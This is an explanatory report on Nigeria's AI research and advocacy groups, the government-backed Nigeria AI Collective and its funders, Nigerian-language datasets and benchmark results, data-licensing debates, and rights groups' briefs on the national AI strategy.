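# Nigeria's AI research community and civil-society advocacy on AI

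## Who does AI research and advocacy in Nigeria, and who pays for it?

Outside companies and government, Nigeria's AI community consists of non-profits, volunteer research networks, universities and digital rights groups. Some train people and build technology, especially for Nigerian languages such as Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. Others press the federal government on how to govern AI. Foreign foundations and technology companies pay for much of this work. Since 2024, the government has brought a good part of it into one network, the Nigeria AI Collective.

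The Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy, under Minister Bosun Tijani, leads on AI policy. Its National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA) regulates and promotes information technology. NITDA runs the National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics (NCAIR), a research and innovation centre that opened in Abuja in November 2020. The ministry produced a draft National AI Strategy in 2024 and the final version, which is a policy rather than a law, in September 2025. The OECD policy database entry *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (NAIS)* (2026) lists the ministry as the lead and NITDA as a key implementing body.

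Among the non-government groups, Data Science Nigeria (DSN), a Lagos non-profit that for a time called itself Data Scientists Network, does training and applied research. Masakhane, a pan-African volunteer community with many Nigerian members, also does language research. Many Nigerian languages are "low-resource", meaning that little digital text or speech exists to train or test an AI system, so much of the work is collecting more. Paradigm Initiative works on digital rights and inclusion in Nigeria and other African countries, and publishes policy briefs on AI. Tech Hive Advisory gives policy advice. The Centre for Journalism Innovation and Development (CJID), which came to AI from media work, trains reporters, builds fact-checking tools and now leads the Collective's work on governance.

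Newer groups have joined them. *Two Years of Nigeria's National AI Strategy* (NCAIR, 2026), a compilation on the government centre's website, lists AI Safety Nigeria, which runs a fellowship and reading groups, and the Responsible AI Governance Initiative, a non-profit in Abuja.

### Data Science Nigeria and its million

Olubayo Adekanmbi founded DSN as a side project in December 2016, while he was a senior executive at the mobile operator MTN Nigeria. It was a non-profit registered in the United States, and at first he paid for most of it himself. In an interview for TechCabal's *My Life In Tech* before DSN was three years old, Adekanmbi described a staff of ten, weekly classes in Lagos, five-day courses in 30 cities, and a week-long residential bootcamp for about 150 people, whom DSN picked through an online data science competition. DSN also gave hard drives holding more than 10,000 recorded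 classes to people without internet access.

"We must increase our inflow beyond relying on grants and sponsorships," Adekanmbi said, and DSN had already started consulting for multinationals. The Gates Foundation had become a client by then, with a first project in 2018, according to a later TechCabal profile, *The former MTN and Airtel executive who wants to democratise AI*. It has continued to fund DSN. Its grant record, *Data Science Nigeria* (2024), lists $99,820 over 12 months for a framework on AI governance and policy. The NCAIR compilation names two other supporters: Google.org, which supports DSN's DeepTech Ready course, and Microsoft, which supported DSN's training of staff at the Nigeria Data Protection Commission, the regulator for personal data. DSN also does technical work for state governments. It used Gates money to build an AI governance platform for Lagos and language-model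 tools for Kano and Kaduna.

DSN's best-known promise, "to raise 1 million AI talents in 10 years", comes from that early interview. Adekanmbi did not say when the ten years began, so the deadline could be December 2026, ten years after DSN's founding, or 2028 or 2029, ten years after the interview. The later profile repeats the one million target without the deadline.

How close is DSN? The organisation's own page, Data Science Nigeria's *Our Founder*, credits it with training over 500,000 young Africans, "both online and offline". The TechCabal profile, from around September 2025, speaks of reaching over 850,000 learners. NCAIR's compilation of April 2026 gives far smaller numbers for individual programmes: over 32,000 participants for the AI bootcamp and over 16,500 for DeepTech Ready, which teaches subjects such as deep learning and computer vision. (A summary page in the same document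 puts DeepTech Ready at over 20,000.)

These figures count people who took part in an activity or whom DSN reached in some other way. They do not show how many passed a test, finished a project or went to work in AI. DSN has not clearly defined "AI talent", so its progress towards one million depends on who is counted. It had reached about 85% of the target by late 2025 if every learner counts, but only about 5% by April 2026 if the count is limited to the bootcamp and DeepTech Ready. Training and certification counts can also differ widely. For Microsoft's separate training scheme in Nigeria, the compilation reports 350,000 people trained and about 43,000 certifications. DSN's self-reported figures are good evidence of wide reach, but not of whether it has met its aim.

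### How Adekanmbi thinks Africans should build AI

Adekanmbi is probably the most visible advocate of locally built AI in this group, and expresses fairly consistent views across the two TechCabal interviews. Adekanmbi puts research before products, saying, "Every great thing we have seen in AI is an outcome of advanced research." DSN therefore publishes peer-reviewed papers, and Adekanmbi stresses reproducibility, meaning that someone elsewhere should be able to apply the same principles and get the same result. As a training organisation, DSN also needed to show that it could do research itself so that people would trust its teaching.

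Adekanmbi argues that AI systems discriminate partly because the data behind them leaves Africans out, and that Nigerians should collect local data themselves rather than wait for others to do it. DSN built an application for collecting data. Where real data is scarce or private, it has worked on synthetic data, which is artificial data made to resemble the real thing.

Adekanmbi also argues for "sovereign AI", the idea that a country should build and govern its own systems under its own rules. In Adekanmbi's view, a country needs talent first and then computing infrastructure before it can talk seriously about sovereignty. Adekanmbi names deepfakes, particularly cloned voices, as the main risk and proposes policy to limit them.

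Adekanmbi co-founded EqualyzAI, a for-profit spin-off from DSN that develops language models for African languages and contexts. Its platform, Equalyz Crowd, pays ordinary people to record speech, and by the time of the later profile it had gathered over 900 hours of Yoruba and Nigerian-accented English from more than 10,000 contributors. Banks and telecom companies are the likely customers for voice services built on such data. Adekanmbi's advice to government that Nigeria needs its own data and models therefore also favours EqualyzAI, though that is no reason to think the advice wrong.

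### How the Nigeria AI Collective works

Tijani announced the Collective on 18 April 2024, at the closing dinner of the four-day workshop that drafted the national strategy. The Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy's *Dr. Tijani Wraps Up Artificial Intelligence Strategy Workshop* (2024) called it a "community of practice", a network whose members learn from each other and work together. The workshop's backers included Google, Meta, Microsoft and Luminate, a foundation set up by eBay founder Pierre Omidyar.

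Luminate then committed $1.5 million over three years to the three organisations that manage the Collective, which Nairametrics reported are DSN, Lagos Business School and CJID. An even split would give each about $167,000 a year, a useful sum for a non-profit but very little for building AI. Tijani launched the Collective in October 2024, according to *Dr. Bosun Tijani Unveils Nigeria AI Collective with $1.5 Million Backing* (Ranjan, 2024).

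The three managers divided the work. According to Nwosu, Lagos Business School leads research and AI training, DSN handles entrepreneurship and innovation, and CJID handles governance, all in collaboration with NCAIR and NITDA. In a statement carried by Sobi FM, Luminate described CJID's role more broadly, as working with other civil-society and media organisations on AI's effects on society and the information people receive. A fourth body, the Policy Innovation Centre, coordinates their work.

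Another launch followed in Lagos in April 2025, for the Collective's "ecosystem" of companies, startups and professional associations. Tijani was chief host to more than 70 people. TechCabal's *Unveiling Nigeria's AI Collective Ecosystem*, an unsigned and promotional account, reports that the Collective unveiled a 13-part video series for executives, a scheme to connect Nigerian AI professionals at home and abroad, a public catalogue of Nigerian AI projects, and networks for particular industries. Adekanmbi named "policy influence" among the Collective's core areas and invited businesses to act as champions for their sectors.

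By November 2025 the Ford Foundation and the AI Collaborative had joined Luminate as supporters, according to Techeconomy's *Nigeria AI Collective Leads the Charge for Homegrown AI Innovation* (2025).

The advocacy happens mostly in CJID's part of the network. CJID coordinates a community of more than 600 members, with separate tracks for civil society, journalists, academics, developers and students. It first brought in 33 civil-society and media organisations for six months of joint projects, as MediaCareerNG's *CJID inaugurates AI Collective CSO/Media Advocacy group* reported. In July 2026 it moved to grants for single organisations and chose seven:

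- African Centre for Media and Information Literacy (AFRICMIL)
- Akin Fadeyi Foundation
- Cedar Foundation for Disability
- Dataphyte Foundation
- Nest Africa AI Innovation Lab
- TechHer
- Webfala Digital Skill for All Initiative

CJID's announcement, reproduced in allAfrica's *Cjid Awards Ai Advocacy Grants to Strengthen Responsible Ai Governance in Nigeria* (2026), did not give the grant amounts. CJID expected the projects to run over "the coming weeks" and to help with public understanding, digital inclusion, policy awareness and accountability. The announcement did not include any demands that the seven would make of government. UNESCO's 2026 assessment of Nigeria's readiness for AI lists CJID under both AI literacy and public advocacy, according to Ezeugwu's *UNESCO Names CJID Among Key Players Shaping Nigeria's AI Ecosystem* (2026), which is based on a CJID statement. The listing is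 outside confirmation that CJID is active in the field, but it does not measure what that activity achieved. The figure of 600 members also does not show how many of them are active.

### Can they criticise the ministry?

The ministry started the Collective, which sits inside NCAIR, a government centre. NCAIR's *Accelerating our collective prosperity through an inclusive AI Ecosystem* sets out the Collective's aims. Under policy advocacy, it puts working with policymakers on "AI-friendly regulations" ahead of advocating for ethical practice. CJID's first advocacy projects were meant to promote responsible adoption in line with the national strategy. A group on such a programme would find it more awkward to argue that the strategy is wrong than to ask the ministry to carry it out well.

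The ministry also gets political credit from the arrangement. In autumn 2024, critics in the technology sector called a government AI fund of ₦100 million too small to matter. According to Nairametrics, the minister, Tijani, replied on television that the government was pooling resources from elsewhere. He cited the foundation Luminate's $1.5 million grant to three independent organisations as the next example.

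The NCAIR compilation is another case. It records progress in the two years after the strategy workshop and has a foreword by Tijani, the minister. Adekanmbi, one of the Collective's managers, led its content, and Olubunmi Ajala, Tijani's technical adviser, was its lead technical editor. It praises DSN's prizes and lists EqualyzAI's products among the country's achievements. Tijani and Adekanmbi both warn in it that the strategy did not cause everything listed, but given who put it together, it is not an outside evaluation.

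Foundations, however, pay for the Collective, so the ministry cannot cut the managers' grants, though it could presumably withdraw access and invitations. The Collective's events also have room for arguments in favour of regulation. In October 2026 it hosted a conference on computing infrastructure in Abuja, which Build Conference's *Build Africa's Shared Compute & AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes as "under the leadership of" the ministry. With the minister in the audience, Luminate's chief executive, Melanie Hui, rejected the claim that regulation slows innovation: "Safeguards are the allies of progress." Hui also praised the Nigerian competition authority for acting against Meta, one of the companies that had backed the strategy workshop. But in the account by THISDAY's *Nigeria Shows Global Tech Giants Are Not Beyond Reach, Says Luminate CEO* (2026), Hui criticised technology companies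 and praised Nigerian institutions. The speech therefore showed only that a funder could criticise Meta in front of the minister, which is much easier than it would be for a grantee to criticise the minister.

In its one relevant statement, a July 2026 announcement, CJID argued that the direction of AI "should not be determined by technology companies and governments alone" and that civil society should contribute to accountability and policy. CJID thereby claimed an independent role, but it did not explain how it would handle a dispute with the ministry that started the network.

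The government has also set up a National AI Trust to guide investment and responsible adoption. At a Warwick Business School event on the Trust's design, the academic Kalina Staykova spoke about how it would retain its independence.

Dependence on funders is a separate problem. CIPESA, an African internet policy organisation, found in *State of Internet Freedom in Africa 2025* (2025) that relying on donors makes the AI tools that Nigerian civic-technology and media groups are trying out less sustainable. If Luminate's three years began with the October 2024 launch, they end in late 2027. The pool of donors is also small. The MacArthur Foundation supports CJID, and its logo appears among the partners and sponsors of the October conference. AFRICMIL, one of CJID's seven grantees, received $50,000 from MacArthur in 2024 for AI training, according to the foundation's *African Centre for Media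 & Information Literacy*. A change of priorities at one or two foundations would affect several of these groups at once.

Stories about CJID in Premium Times, a leading Nigerian news site, are better read as CJID's own account than as outside reporting, because CJID's chief executive, Dapo Olorunyomi, is also the site's publisher. The site ran the July grants announcement, *CJID awards AI advocacy grants to 7 CSOs* (Premium Times, 2026), with "Press Release" in place of an author. On 25 October 2026 it published two staff-written stories about visits from CJID's funders, *Luminate Group visits CJID, praises partnership on AI governance* (Bakare, 2026) and *MacArthur Foundation visits CJID, Premium Times, reaffirms support for media accountability* (Bakare, 2026). The summaries of both stories disclose that Olorunyomi holds both positions.

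## What have Nigerian researchers built, and what did they find?

Nigerian researchers have mostly built datasets, tests and small language models. Their work is easier to judge than non-profits' reports of how many people they have trained, because the researchers usually publish their data, their scores and their doubts about both. Many of them work abroad, including David Adelani, who co-wrote much of the research below and is at McGill University in Montreal.

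Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin count as low-resource languages despite having tens of millions of speakers each. *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020) compared each language's number of speakers with the size of its Wikipedia. Yoruba had 39.8 million speakers and 32,572 articles, and Igbo had 27 million speakers and 1,487 articles, while Afrikaans had 17.5 million speakers and 91,002 articles. The wider web is similar. *AfriqueLLM* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combined three large text collections and got 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of Hausa, 318 million of Igbo and 258 million of Yoruba, compared with 5.3 billion of Afrikaans. Pidgin has only about 1,600 Wikipedia articles, but *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) found that models handle it better than this suggests, because it derives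 from English.

The shortage perpetuates itself because people write little online in languages that lack keyboards and software, which leaves developers with little text for building that software.

### How Masakhane works

Masakhane began in 2019 at the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine-learning school. At the time, few people in the field could check work on African languages. Five of the 2,695 institutional affiliations at the five main language-technology conferences in 2018 were African. Researchers elsewhere were collecting text they could not read, and missed faulty spelling and mismatched translations.

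Masakhane lets speakers take part at every stage, whereas ordinary crowdsourcing only has them supply data. They can choose or write the text, translate it, train a model and correct its output, and they can move between these roles. Participants need no qualifications. Newcomers get tutorials that run on free online computing, and members vote on meeting agendas. Within a year, Masakhane had over 400 participants from at least 20 countries. One Nigerian team was translating its own writing, including religious stories and undergraduate theses, into Yoruba and Igbo.

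Authorship is part of the community's method. *Masakhane* (2020), its founding paper, lists the symbol ∀ ("for all") first, to represent the whole community, followed by the other authors in random order. More recent papers by members sometimes list who did what. *The ÌròyìnSpeech Text Corpus* (Túbòsún, Aremu and colleagues, 2026), a release of 24,905 Yoruba sentences, counts selecting data and writing the recording software as author contributions.

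The best evidence on whether this approach produces better research is a small exercise in which 11 volunteers corrected 707 machine translations in nine languages. The Igbo and Yoruba models had almost the same amount of training data and similar automatic scores on religious texts. On a COVID-19 questionnaire, however, the Igbo translations needed edits equal to about 85% of their length and the Yoruba ones only 9%. One reason was that the Igbo model mixed dialects and the evaluator had to settle on one. On TED talks the two languages needed similar amounts of editing, 55% and 51%, so the exact figures do not mean much with so few evaluators. But the speakers did find a problem that the automatic scores had missed.

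### NaijaSenti, from tweets to results

In *NaijaSenti*, Muhammad, Adelani and colleagues (2022) set out to make sentiment analysis work for Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Pidgin. Sentiment analysis, which sorts text into positive, negative and neutral, is one of the simpler tasks in language technology, but their account shows that even a simple dataset takes a lot of labour.

Twitter let researchers filter tweets by 70 languages, but Amharic was the only African one. The team therefore searched for common words, emojis, hashtags and the accounts of news outlets. This brought in many tweets in the wrong language (searching for the Igbo word "nke" also turned up Hausa), so they limited their searches to within 25 miles of places where people mainly speak the target language. They then ran language detectors, and had to build their own for Pidgin. They also removed retweets, duplicates and tweets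 of fewer than three words.

Three native speakers per language, supervised by a coordinator, labelled each tweet as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. They agreed poorly in the first two practice rounds, so the team simplified the instructions. Some tweets have no clear label. Without the marks that show tone in Yoruba, "Awon omo fo abo" can mean either that the children washed the dishes or that they broke them.

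The team had a rule for each kind of disagreement:

- If all three annotators chose different labels, the team dropped the tweet.
- If two chose positive and one neutral, positive stood.
- If two chose positive and one negative, the majority did not simply win. An independent annotator decided.

The final benchmark keeps only the positive, negative and neutral labels. In the table from Muhammad and colleagues, agreement ranges from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). The F1 score, which penalises both missed and false labels, has a maximum of 100.

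| Language | Tweets labelled | Tweets kept | Agreement | Best model (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 35,000 | 27,260 | 0.61 | 81.5 |
| Igbo | 29,000 | 23,288 | 0.52 | 81.2 |
| Pidgin | 30,000 | 17,243 | 0.46 | 73.3 |
| Yoruba | 33,000 | 27,396 | 0.60 | 80.9 |

The "kept" figures are approximate because the paper's training and test sets add up to different totals (21,017 for Pidgin, for example). Agreement got worse as the work went on, although the team had expected practice to improve it.

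AfriBERTa, a model trained on less than a gigabyte of text, all in African languages, averaged 78.3, slightly ahead of a general model more than four times its size. The more useful result is that a small amount of labelled local data worked better than a much larger amount of English data for Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. Models trained on 11,763 English tweets averaged 49.9 at best across the Nigerian languages. For those three, training on 100 local tweets was enough to beat the English training, and 1,000 brought the score to about 70. The group later extended the work in *AfriSenti* (2023) to over 110,000 tweets in 14 African languages.

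### IrokoBench and the gap with English

*IrokoBench* (Adelani, Ojo and colleagues, 2024) tests models on harder tasks in 17 African languages, including Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba but not Pidgin. Models answer multiple-choice questions in five subjects, solve school mathematics problems, and classify pairs of sentences by whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Professional translators spent about two months translating existing tests from English (or from French, for three languages), and a coordinator for each language reviewed the results. Translated questions can read unnaturally, but the team accepted this so that every language would have the same questions.

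OpenAI's GPT-4o was the best model they tested. Its scores, in per cent, were:

| Task | English | Hausa | Igbo | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject knowledge | 87.4 | 67.2 | 67.2 | 61.2 |
| Mathematics | 84.0 | 64.8 | 57.6 | 62.0 |
| Inference | 89.2 | 75.2 | 68.2 | 64.5 |

The gap runs from 14 to 26 points. Machine-translating the questions into English first helped most open models, which anyone can download. Gemma 2 27B, Google's open model, rose from an average of 37 to 48 across the African languages. GPT-4o fell from 59 to 50, presumably because translation errors lowered its score more than the switch to English raised it.

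The strongest models have since closed much of this gap. *Afri-MCQA* (2026) reports results on two of the same tasks for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model. On average across African languages, it trailed its English score by 10.5 points on subject knowledge and 13.4 on inference, where GPT-4o had trailed by 27.4 and 24.9. The two averages may not cover the same languages, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Small open models, the kind a Nigerian start-up could afford to run itself, remain far behind. One with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) trailed its English scores by 38 and 47 points.

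Tests of newer models also find a gap, though few allow a direct comparison with IrokoBench. In *AfrIFact* (2026), a fact-checking test, GPT-5.2 did much better than its rivals, but scores were still higher in English than in African languages, and Yoruba was among the weaker languages. In *AfriSUD* (2026), a grammar test, Gemini 3.1 Pro was given one example and correctly labelled the parts of speech for 77% of words in Hausa, 79% in Yoruba and 86% in Pidgin. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) also found consistently better results in English, but it tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0, which are now old.

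The most informative recent test is NaijaFacts, from staff at Amazon Web Services and Obafemi Awolowo University in Nigeria. Native speakers wrote 100 questions on population and health statistics, such as the national fertility rate. Afolabi and colleagues put them to eight models in English and the four Nigerian languages, asking the same questions about Nigeria, Britain and the United States. Comparing answers across languages helps separate missing knowledge, where a model is wrong in every language, from a language problem, where it is right in English but wrong in Yoruba, for example.

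The models mostly lacked the facts needed to answer the Nigerian questions. GPT-5.6 got 28% of them right in English and between 22% and 31% in the Nigerian languages. Claude Opus 5 also got 28% in English, and 21% to 26% in the others. The three best models scored 66% to 79% on questions about Britain and the United States. Letting models answer in English when the question was in a Nigerian language changed the average by less than two points. Language still made a large difference on subjects the models knew more about. Across all eight models, accuracy on British and American questions fell from about 50% in English to 27% in Yoruba.

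The exact numbers are not very reliable. A difference of a few points on 100 questions is noise, and 81 of the Nigerian answers come from a single survey report, so a model that had learned that report's contents would have scored much higher. The result also doesn't hold for every topic about Africa. *Afri-MCQA* found language to be the bigger obstacle, but it asked about everyday culture, which is better covered online. When Afolabi and colleagues gave their best model English questions about all 54 African countries, it scored 96% on culture and 26% on statistics.

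The language gap has narrowed for the best models on the kind of question in IrokoBench. The shortage of facts about Nigeria is a separate problem that improving models' Yoruba will not fix. *Wazobia Eval* (2026) now tests models in Pidgin, which IrokoBench left out, and covers emotion, sarcasm and cultural reasoning.

### Dialects and hate speech

Tests of language technology in Yoruba normally cover only standard Yoruba. In *Voices Unheard*, Ahia, Aremu and colleagues (2024) measured how well the technology works for speakers of other dialects. Their dataset, YORULECT, contains the same 1,506 sentences from news, religious texts and TED talks in standard Yoruba and three regional dialects (Ifẹ̀, Ìlàjẹ and Ìjẹ̀bú). Native speakers adapted the text, and others helped to record about three hours of speech in each of standard Yoruba, Ifẹ̀ and Ìlàjẹ.

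Google Translate was the best system at translating the sentences into English. On BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100, it scored 43 for standard Yoruba, 18 for Ìjẹ̀bú, 17 for Ifẹ̀ and 13 for Ìlàjẹ. Even the best speech recognition system had an error rate of 73% on standard Yoruba and about 85% on the two dialects.

After further training on only about 800 sentences per dialect, a small open translation model scored higher than Google Translate on all three dialects by BLEU, an automatic measure of translation quality. Human raters also preferred the small model for Ifẹ̀ and Ìjẹ̀bú but slightly preferred Google Translate for Ìlàjẹ, so BLEU somewhat overstated the small model's quality.

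Hateful posts are rare, so researchers build most hate-speech datasets by searching for slurs. Detectors then look good in tests because the tests are full of obvious cases. For *NaijaHate*, a World Bank study, Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) had four Nigerian annotators (Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Fulani) label 35,976 tweets, three per tweet. The set included 30,000 randomly drawn tweets, of which only 0.16% were hateful.

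On the usual kind of test, the best detectors had an average precision of 83–90%, meaning that they ranked hateful tweets well above harmless ones. On the random tweets, it was about 34%. Perspective, a widely used commercial detector, fell from 60% to 4%. Part of the fall occurred because the random sample held just 49 hateful tweets, so false alarms easily outnumbered them, but platforms face the same problem. Detectors trained on American data also made mistakes that a Nigerian would not. One flagged the Hausa for "how are you" because it contains a word that is an antisemitic slur in the United States.

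Tonneau and colleagues concluded that fully automatic moderation would not work. If people reviewed the 1% of tweets that the best detector ranked highest, about 9,200 a day, they would catch about 60% of the hateful tweets. To catch 76%, they would have to review ten times as many. The findings apply more to Nigerian English than to Nigerian languages, because 77% of the tweets they collected were in English and only about 1% each in Hausa and Yoruba. *A multilingual dataset for offensive language and hate speech detection* (2024) covers tweets in Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo.

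### DSN's research, SabiYarn and N-ATLaS

For *NaijaNER* (2021), DSN's researchers used 50 labelled articles to train systems to pick out names of people, places and organisations. The F1 scores were 67 for Pidgin, 46 for Yoruba, 45 for Hausa and 35 for Igbo, a start but not yet good enough for a usable product. Adekanmbi emphasised reproducibility, but by 2022 Muhammad and colleagues had found that the link to an earlier DSN dataset of Pidgin tweets no longer worked.

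In 2024 Adekanmbi and two DSN colleagues, Lawal and Soronnadi, tested language models on primary-school science in Yoruba. *NaijaNLP* (2025), a survey of research on Nigerian languages, cites their study. Such tests matter if schools are to use AI tutors, and results from IrokoBench suggest that how well models perform in Yoruba depends heavily on the subject. GPT-4o answered 80% of elementary mathematics questions correctly in Yoruba, compared with 88% in English, but only 53% of high-school geography questions, compared with 93% in English.

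Nigerians have also built their own models. A small independent team built SabiYarn, which has about 125 million parameters, and trained it on text in several Nigerian languages. The Lagos company Awarri worked with the communications ministry to build N-ATLaS, an eight-billion-parameter model, by further training Meta's Llama 3. The wider community mainly contributed data. Tijani, the minister, said in 2024 that over 7,000 fellows of the ministry's technical training scheme would support the project.

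On the Nigerian questions in NaijaFacts, N-ATLaS scored 15% in English, 12% in Hausa, 11% in Pidgin, 8% in Yoruba and 6% in Igbo. Igbo came last even though the model's makers had used about 200,000 Igbo training examples, as many as for Hausa or Yoruba, and their own human raters had preferred its Igbo to its Yoruba. Evidently, the model could be fluent in a language without being able to answer factual questions in it. Afolabi and colleagues treat this as a failure of local adaptation, which seems a little harsh, because N-ATLaS's average score in the four Nigerian languages matched that of Qwen3, a Chinese model nearly 30 times its size, and beat that of the still larger Mistral Large 3. They also did not test the original Llama 3, so their results cannot show how much the Nigerian training changed.

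Work by Yu and colleagues, including Adelani, suggests that models for African languages need training on more than text in those languages. When they trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model further on African-language text alone, its translation improved sharply, but its mathematics score fell from 24.1 to 23.8 and its subject-knowledge score from 48.2 to 46.7. Adding computer code, mathematics and machine-translated English material raised the mathematics score to 30.9 and restored the knowledge score.

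### Who owns the voices?

All of this work depends on text and speech from Nigerians, and foreign funders paid for much of the collecting. The Lacuna Fund, founded by the Rockefeller Foundation, Google.org and a Canadian government agency, supported both NaijaSenti and IrokoBench. African Next Voices, a far bigger project, used $2.2 million from the Gates Foundation to record about 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. DSN ran the Nigerian part. The project's policy is to make the recordings open.

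Critics say such projects are extractive because speakers are paid once, anyone may then use the recordings, and the companies best placed to profit are abroad. Nigerians could end up paying for services that depend on their own speech. The payments to contributors are also small. For 1,020 IrokoBench samples, Adelani and colleagues paid $355.86 in Nigeria, about 35 cents each, and $549.78 in South Africa. They chose a licence that allows commercial use if users give credit and share adapted versions on the same terms.

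The case for open data is that closed data has held back work on these languages. When Muhammad and colleagues looked for earlier sentiment datasets in the four languages, they found that hardly any were freely available, and each new group had to start again. Nigerian students and start-ups are the least able to pay for access. Open data also gives foreign companies less excuse to leave out Nigerian languages. DSN has an interest in both open and closed data, since its spin-off EqualyzAI collects speech for commercial use while African Next Voices gives speech data away.

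Lawyers and researchers have proposed licences that fall between open and closed. The Nwulite Obodo licence, from the legal scholars Chijioke Okorie and Melissa Omino, offers easier terms to users in Africa and other developing countries, while users elsewhere are expected to return some benefit to the communities behind the data. The Esethu licence, which came out of work at the South African company Lelapa AI, charges commercial users from outside Africa a fee that funds more data collection.

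Both licences seem fairer than a single payment, but neither is easy to enforce. An outsider can rarely tell what a company trained its model on, and a foreign company could obtain the data through an African subsidiary. The licences also do little for the people who wrote the tweets in NaijaSenti and NaijaHate, whom nobody paid. Terms that depend on the user's location could restrict people they weren't meant to, since several of the Nigerians who did most to build these datasets work in Canada, the United States or Britain.

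## What did rights groups ask for, and how much reached the national strategy?

The fullest record of what Nigerian rights groups wanted from a national AI strategy is in two briefs that Paradigm Initiative published in November 2021 and October 2022, when NITDA and NCAIR were working on an earlier attempt at a strategy. The strategy Nigeria published in September 2025 promises an ethics assessment and an independent regulator, which is fairly close to what Paradigm Initiative sought. It does not seem to limit how police and security agencies use AI, or give people a way to complain when a system harms them.

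### Effoduh's brief and the security agencies

Jake Okechukwu Effoduh, a legal scholar, wrote the first brief, *Towards A Rights-Respecting Artificial Intelligence Policy for Nigeria* (2021). Effoduh noted that Nigeria imports more than 90% of its software and that most AI systems in the country come from abroad or run there, so much depends on how public bodies buy them. Effoduh wanted these buyers to describe the problem they need to solve, not prescribe a product, and to insist on open licences so that one supplier cannot lock them in. Suppliers would have to share knowledge with Nigerians and meet standards of "algorithmic accountability", meaning that someone can explain what a system does and answer for it.

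Effoduh also wanted a human rights impact assessment of every AI system before its adoption in Nigeria. This very broad demand would cover spam filters as well as face-recognition cameras, and Effoduh did not say who would carry out the assessments.

The brief is firmest on policing, criminal justice, immigration and national security. Software that predicts crime learns from past records, so it can repeat any ethnic or religious bias in them. Effoduh argued that flagging people as likely terrorists because of their travel history or religion goes against the presumption of innocence in Nigeria's constitution. Systems that claim to read emotions from faces are also open to bias and misreading. Because all such outputs are only probabilities, Effoduh concluded that officials should not base decisions on an AI assessment alone, and that such an assessment should never by itself justify suspicion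 of a person.

This still fell well short of a ban. Effoduh cited a call from the UN human rights office for a moratorium on technology such as real-time face recognition in public places, but recommended only that Nigeria "limit or justify" AI in these fields. Under that wording, police could presumably still use AI if they offered a justification.

The brief documents one such purchase. In 2020 the aviation ministry acquired two robots with AI features to identify and screen passengers, and deployed them at Abuja airport. Effoduh cited them as an example of how suddenly the pandemic had pushed Nigeria towards digital technology, which left people's data open to commercial exploitation or worse. Effoduh did not accuse the ministry of misusing the robots.

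*Nigeria's AI Governance Approach* (2026), a report by Buza and Taha written with AI Safety Nigeria, explains that the Cybercrimes (Amendment) Act of 2024 requires service providers to keep traffic data and subscriber information for two years. Such records can show who contacted whom and when. In 2025 CIPESA, the African internet policy group, asked the government to reform the Cybercrimes Act to prevent abuse, and called for a comprehensive AI law and a well-funded independent agency. It also asked the government to be open about its use of AI in sensitive areas, a request rights researchers were still making four years after Effoduh's brief.

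### The 2022 appeal to NCAIR

Khadijah El-Usman of Paradigm Initiative wrote the second brief, *A Human Centric Artificial Intelligence Policy In Nigeria* (2022), as an appeal from civil society to NCAIR. Its twelve endorsers included Tech Hive Advisory, the Internet Society's Nigerian chapter and the Nigeria Network of NGOs. The brief draws on UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and proposes seven principles: proportionality, fairness and non-discrimination, safety and security, privacy, transparency, human oversight, and collaboration among all stakeholders.

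Some of these principles set specific requirements. Proportionality means that a system should do no more than its lawful purpose requires, and any harm must be proportionate to the benefit. Transparency means that whoever deploys a system should disclose which decisions they make with it and what violations may have resulted. Human oversight includes oversight by the public as well as by an individual operator.

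"Safety" in this brief means keeping people, the environment and ecosystems from harm throughout a system's life. Those who deploy the system are responsible for finding and removing the risks, and El-Usman recommended impact assessments partly for that purpose. Much of the AI field uses the word more narrowly, often to mean preventing very capable systems from escaping human control. El-Usman's definition is broad enough to include that danger but does not single it out, and it does not provide a test of when a system is safe enough to use.

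Paradigm Initiative had counted at least 75 organisations using AI in Nigeria, and El-Usman wanted the government to consult them all, along with civil society, the National Human Rights Commission, lawmakers and the courts. El-Usman also asked the government to publish the implementation plan together with the strategy, so that the strategy would not sit unused. The other request was for email addresses, web portals and dedicated complaints staff through which people could seek remedy.

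El-Usman cited Effoduh's brief but left out its limits on security uses. Law-enforcement agencies and the Office of the National Security Adviser appear in the 2022 text only as bodies the government should consult. The twelve endorsers therefore backed general principles but not limits on security uses, which would have been the hardest demand for the government to accept.

### From the workshop to the final text

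Tijani became minister in 2023 and started afresh, calling on researchers of Nigerian descent around the world to help write a strategy. The April 2024 workshop followed and produced a draft, the *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) of the communications ministry (FMCIDE). The draft reports that more than 120 people took part in eight working groups, including one on ethics and social impact and another on safety and regulation. Each group set goals, chose initiatives to meet them, and presented the results to the others for comment.

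Tijani released an unfinished draft on 3 August 2024 and invited the public to comment. El-Usman had asked for an implementation plan, but the chapter with that title contained only four headings and no text.

At least one critic published a response in full. In *The Draft National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy*, Babalola, who works in data protection, called the draft a "diminution" of privacy and data protection and complained that its introduction did not make its purpose clear. Babalola published the comments "for posterity's sake", because the government had already tried to draft a strategy in 2021. Public feedback, expert reviews and online sessions continued until January 2025, according to the OECD's entry, *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (NAIS)*.

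Tijani then announced the strategy at the Collective's Lagos event in April 2025, as reported in Nairametrics' *Nigeria launches National AI Strategy to drive AI development and productivity* (2025). The ministry published the final text in September.

That version, NCAIR's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, ends with a list of contributors, which is the best evidence of who took part. It has 151 entries, though DSN's Adekanmbi appears twice. Universities supplied many of the names. Some other groups had these totals:

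| Organisation | Entries |
|---|---|
| Huawei, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Google together | 22 |
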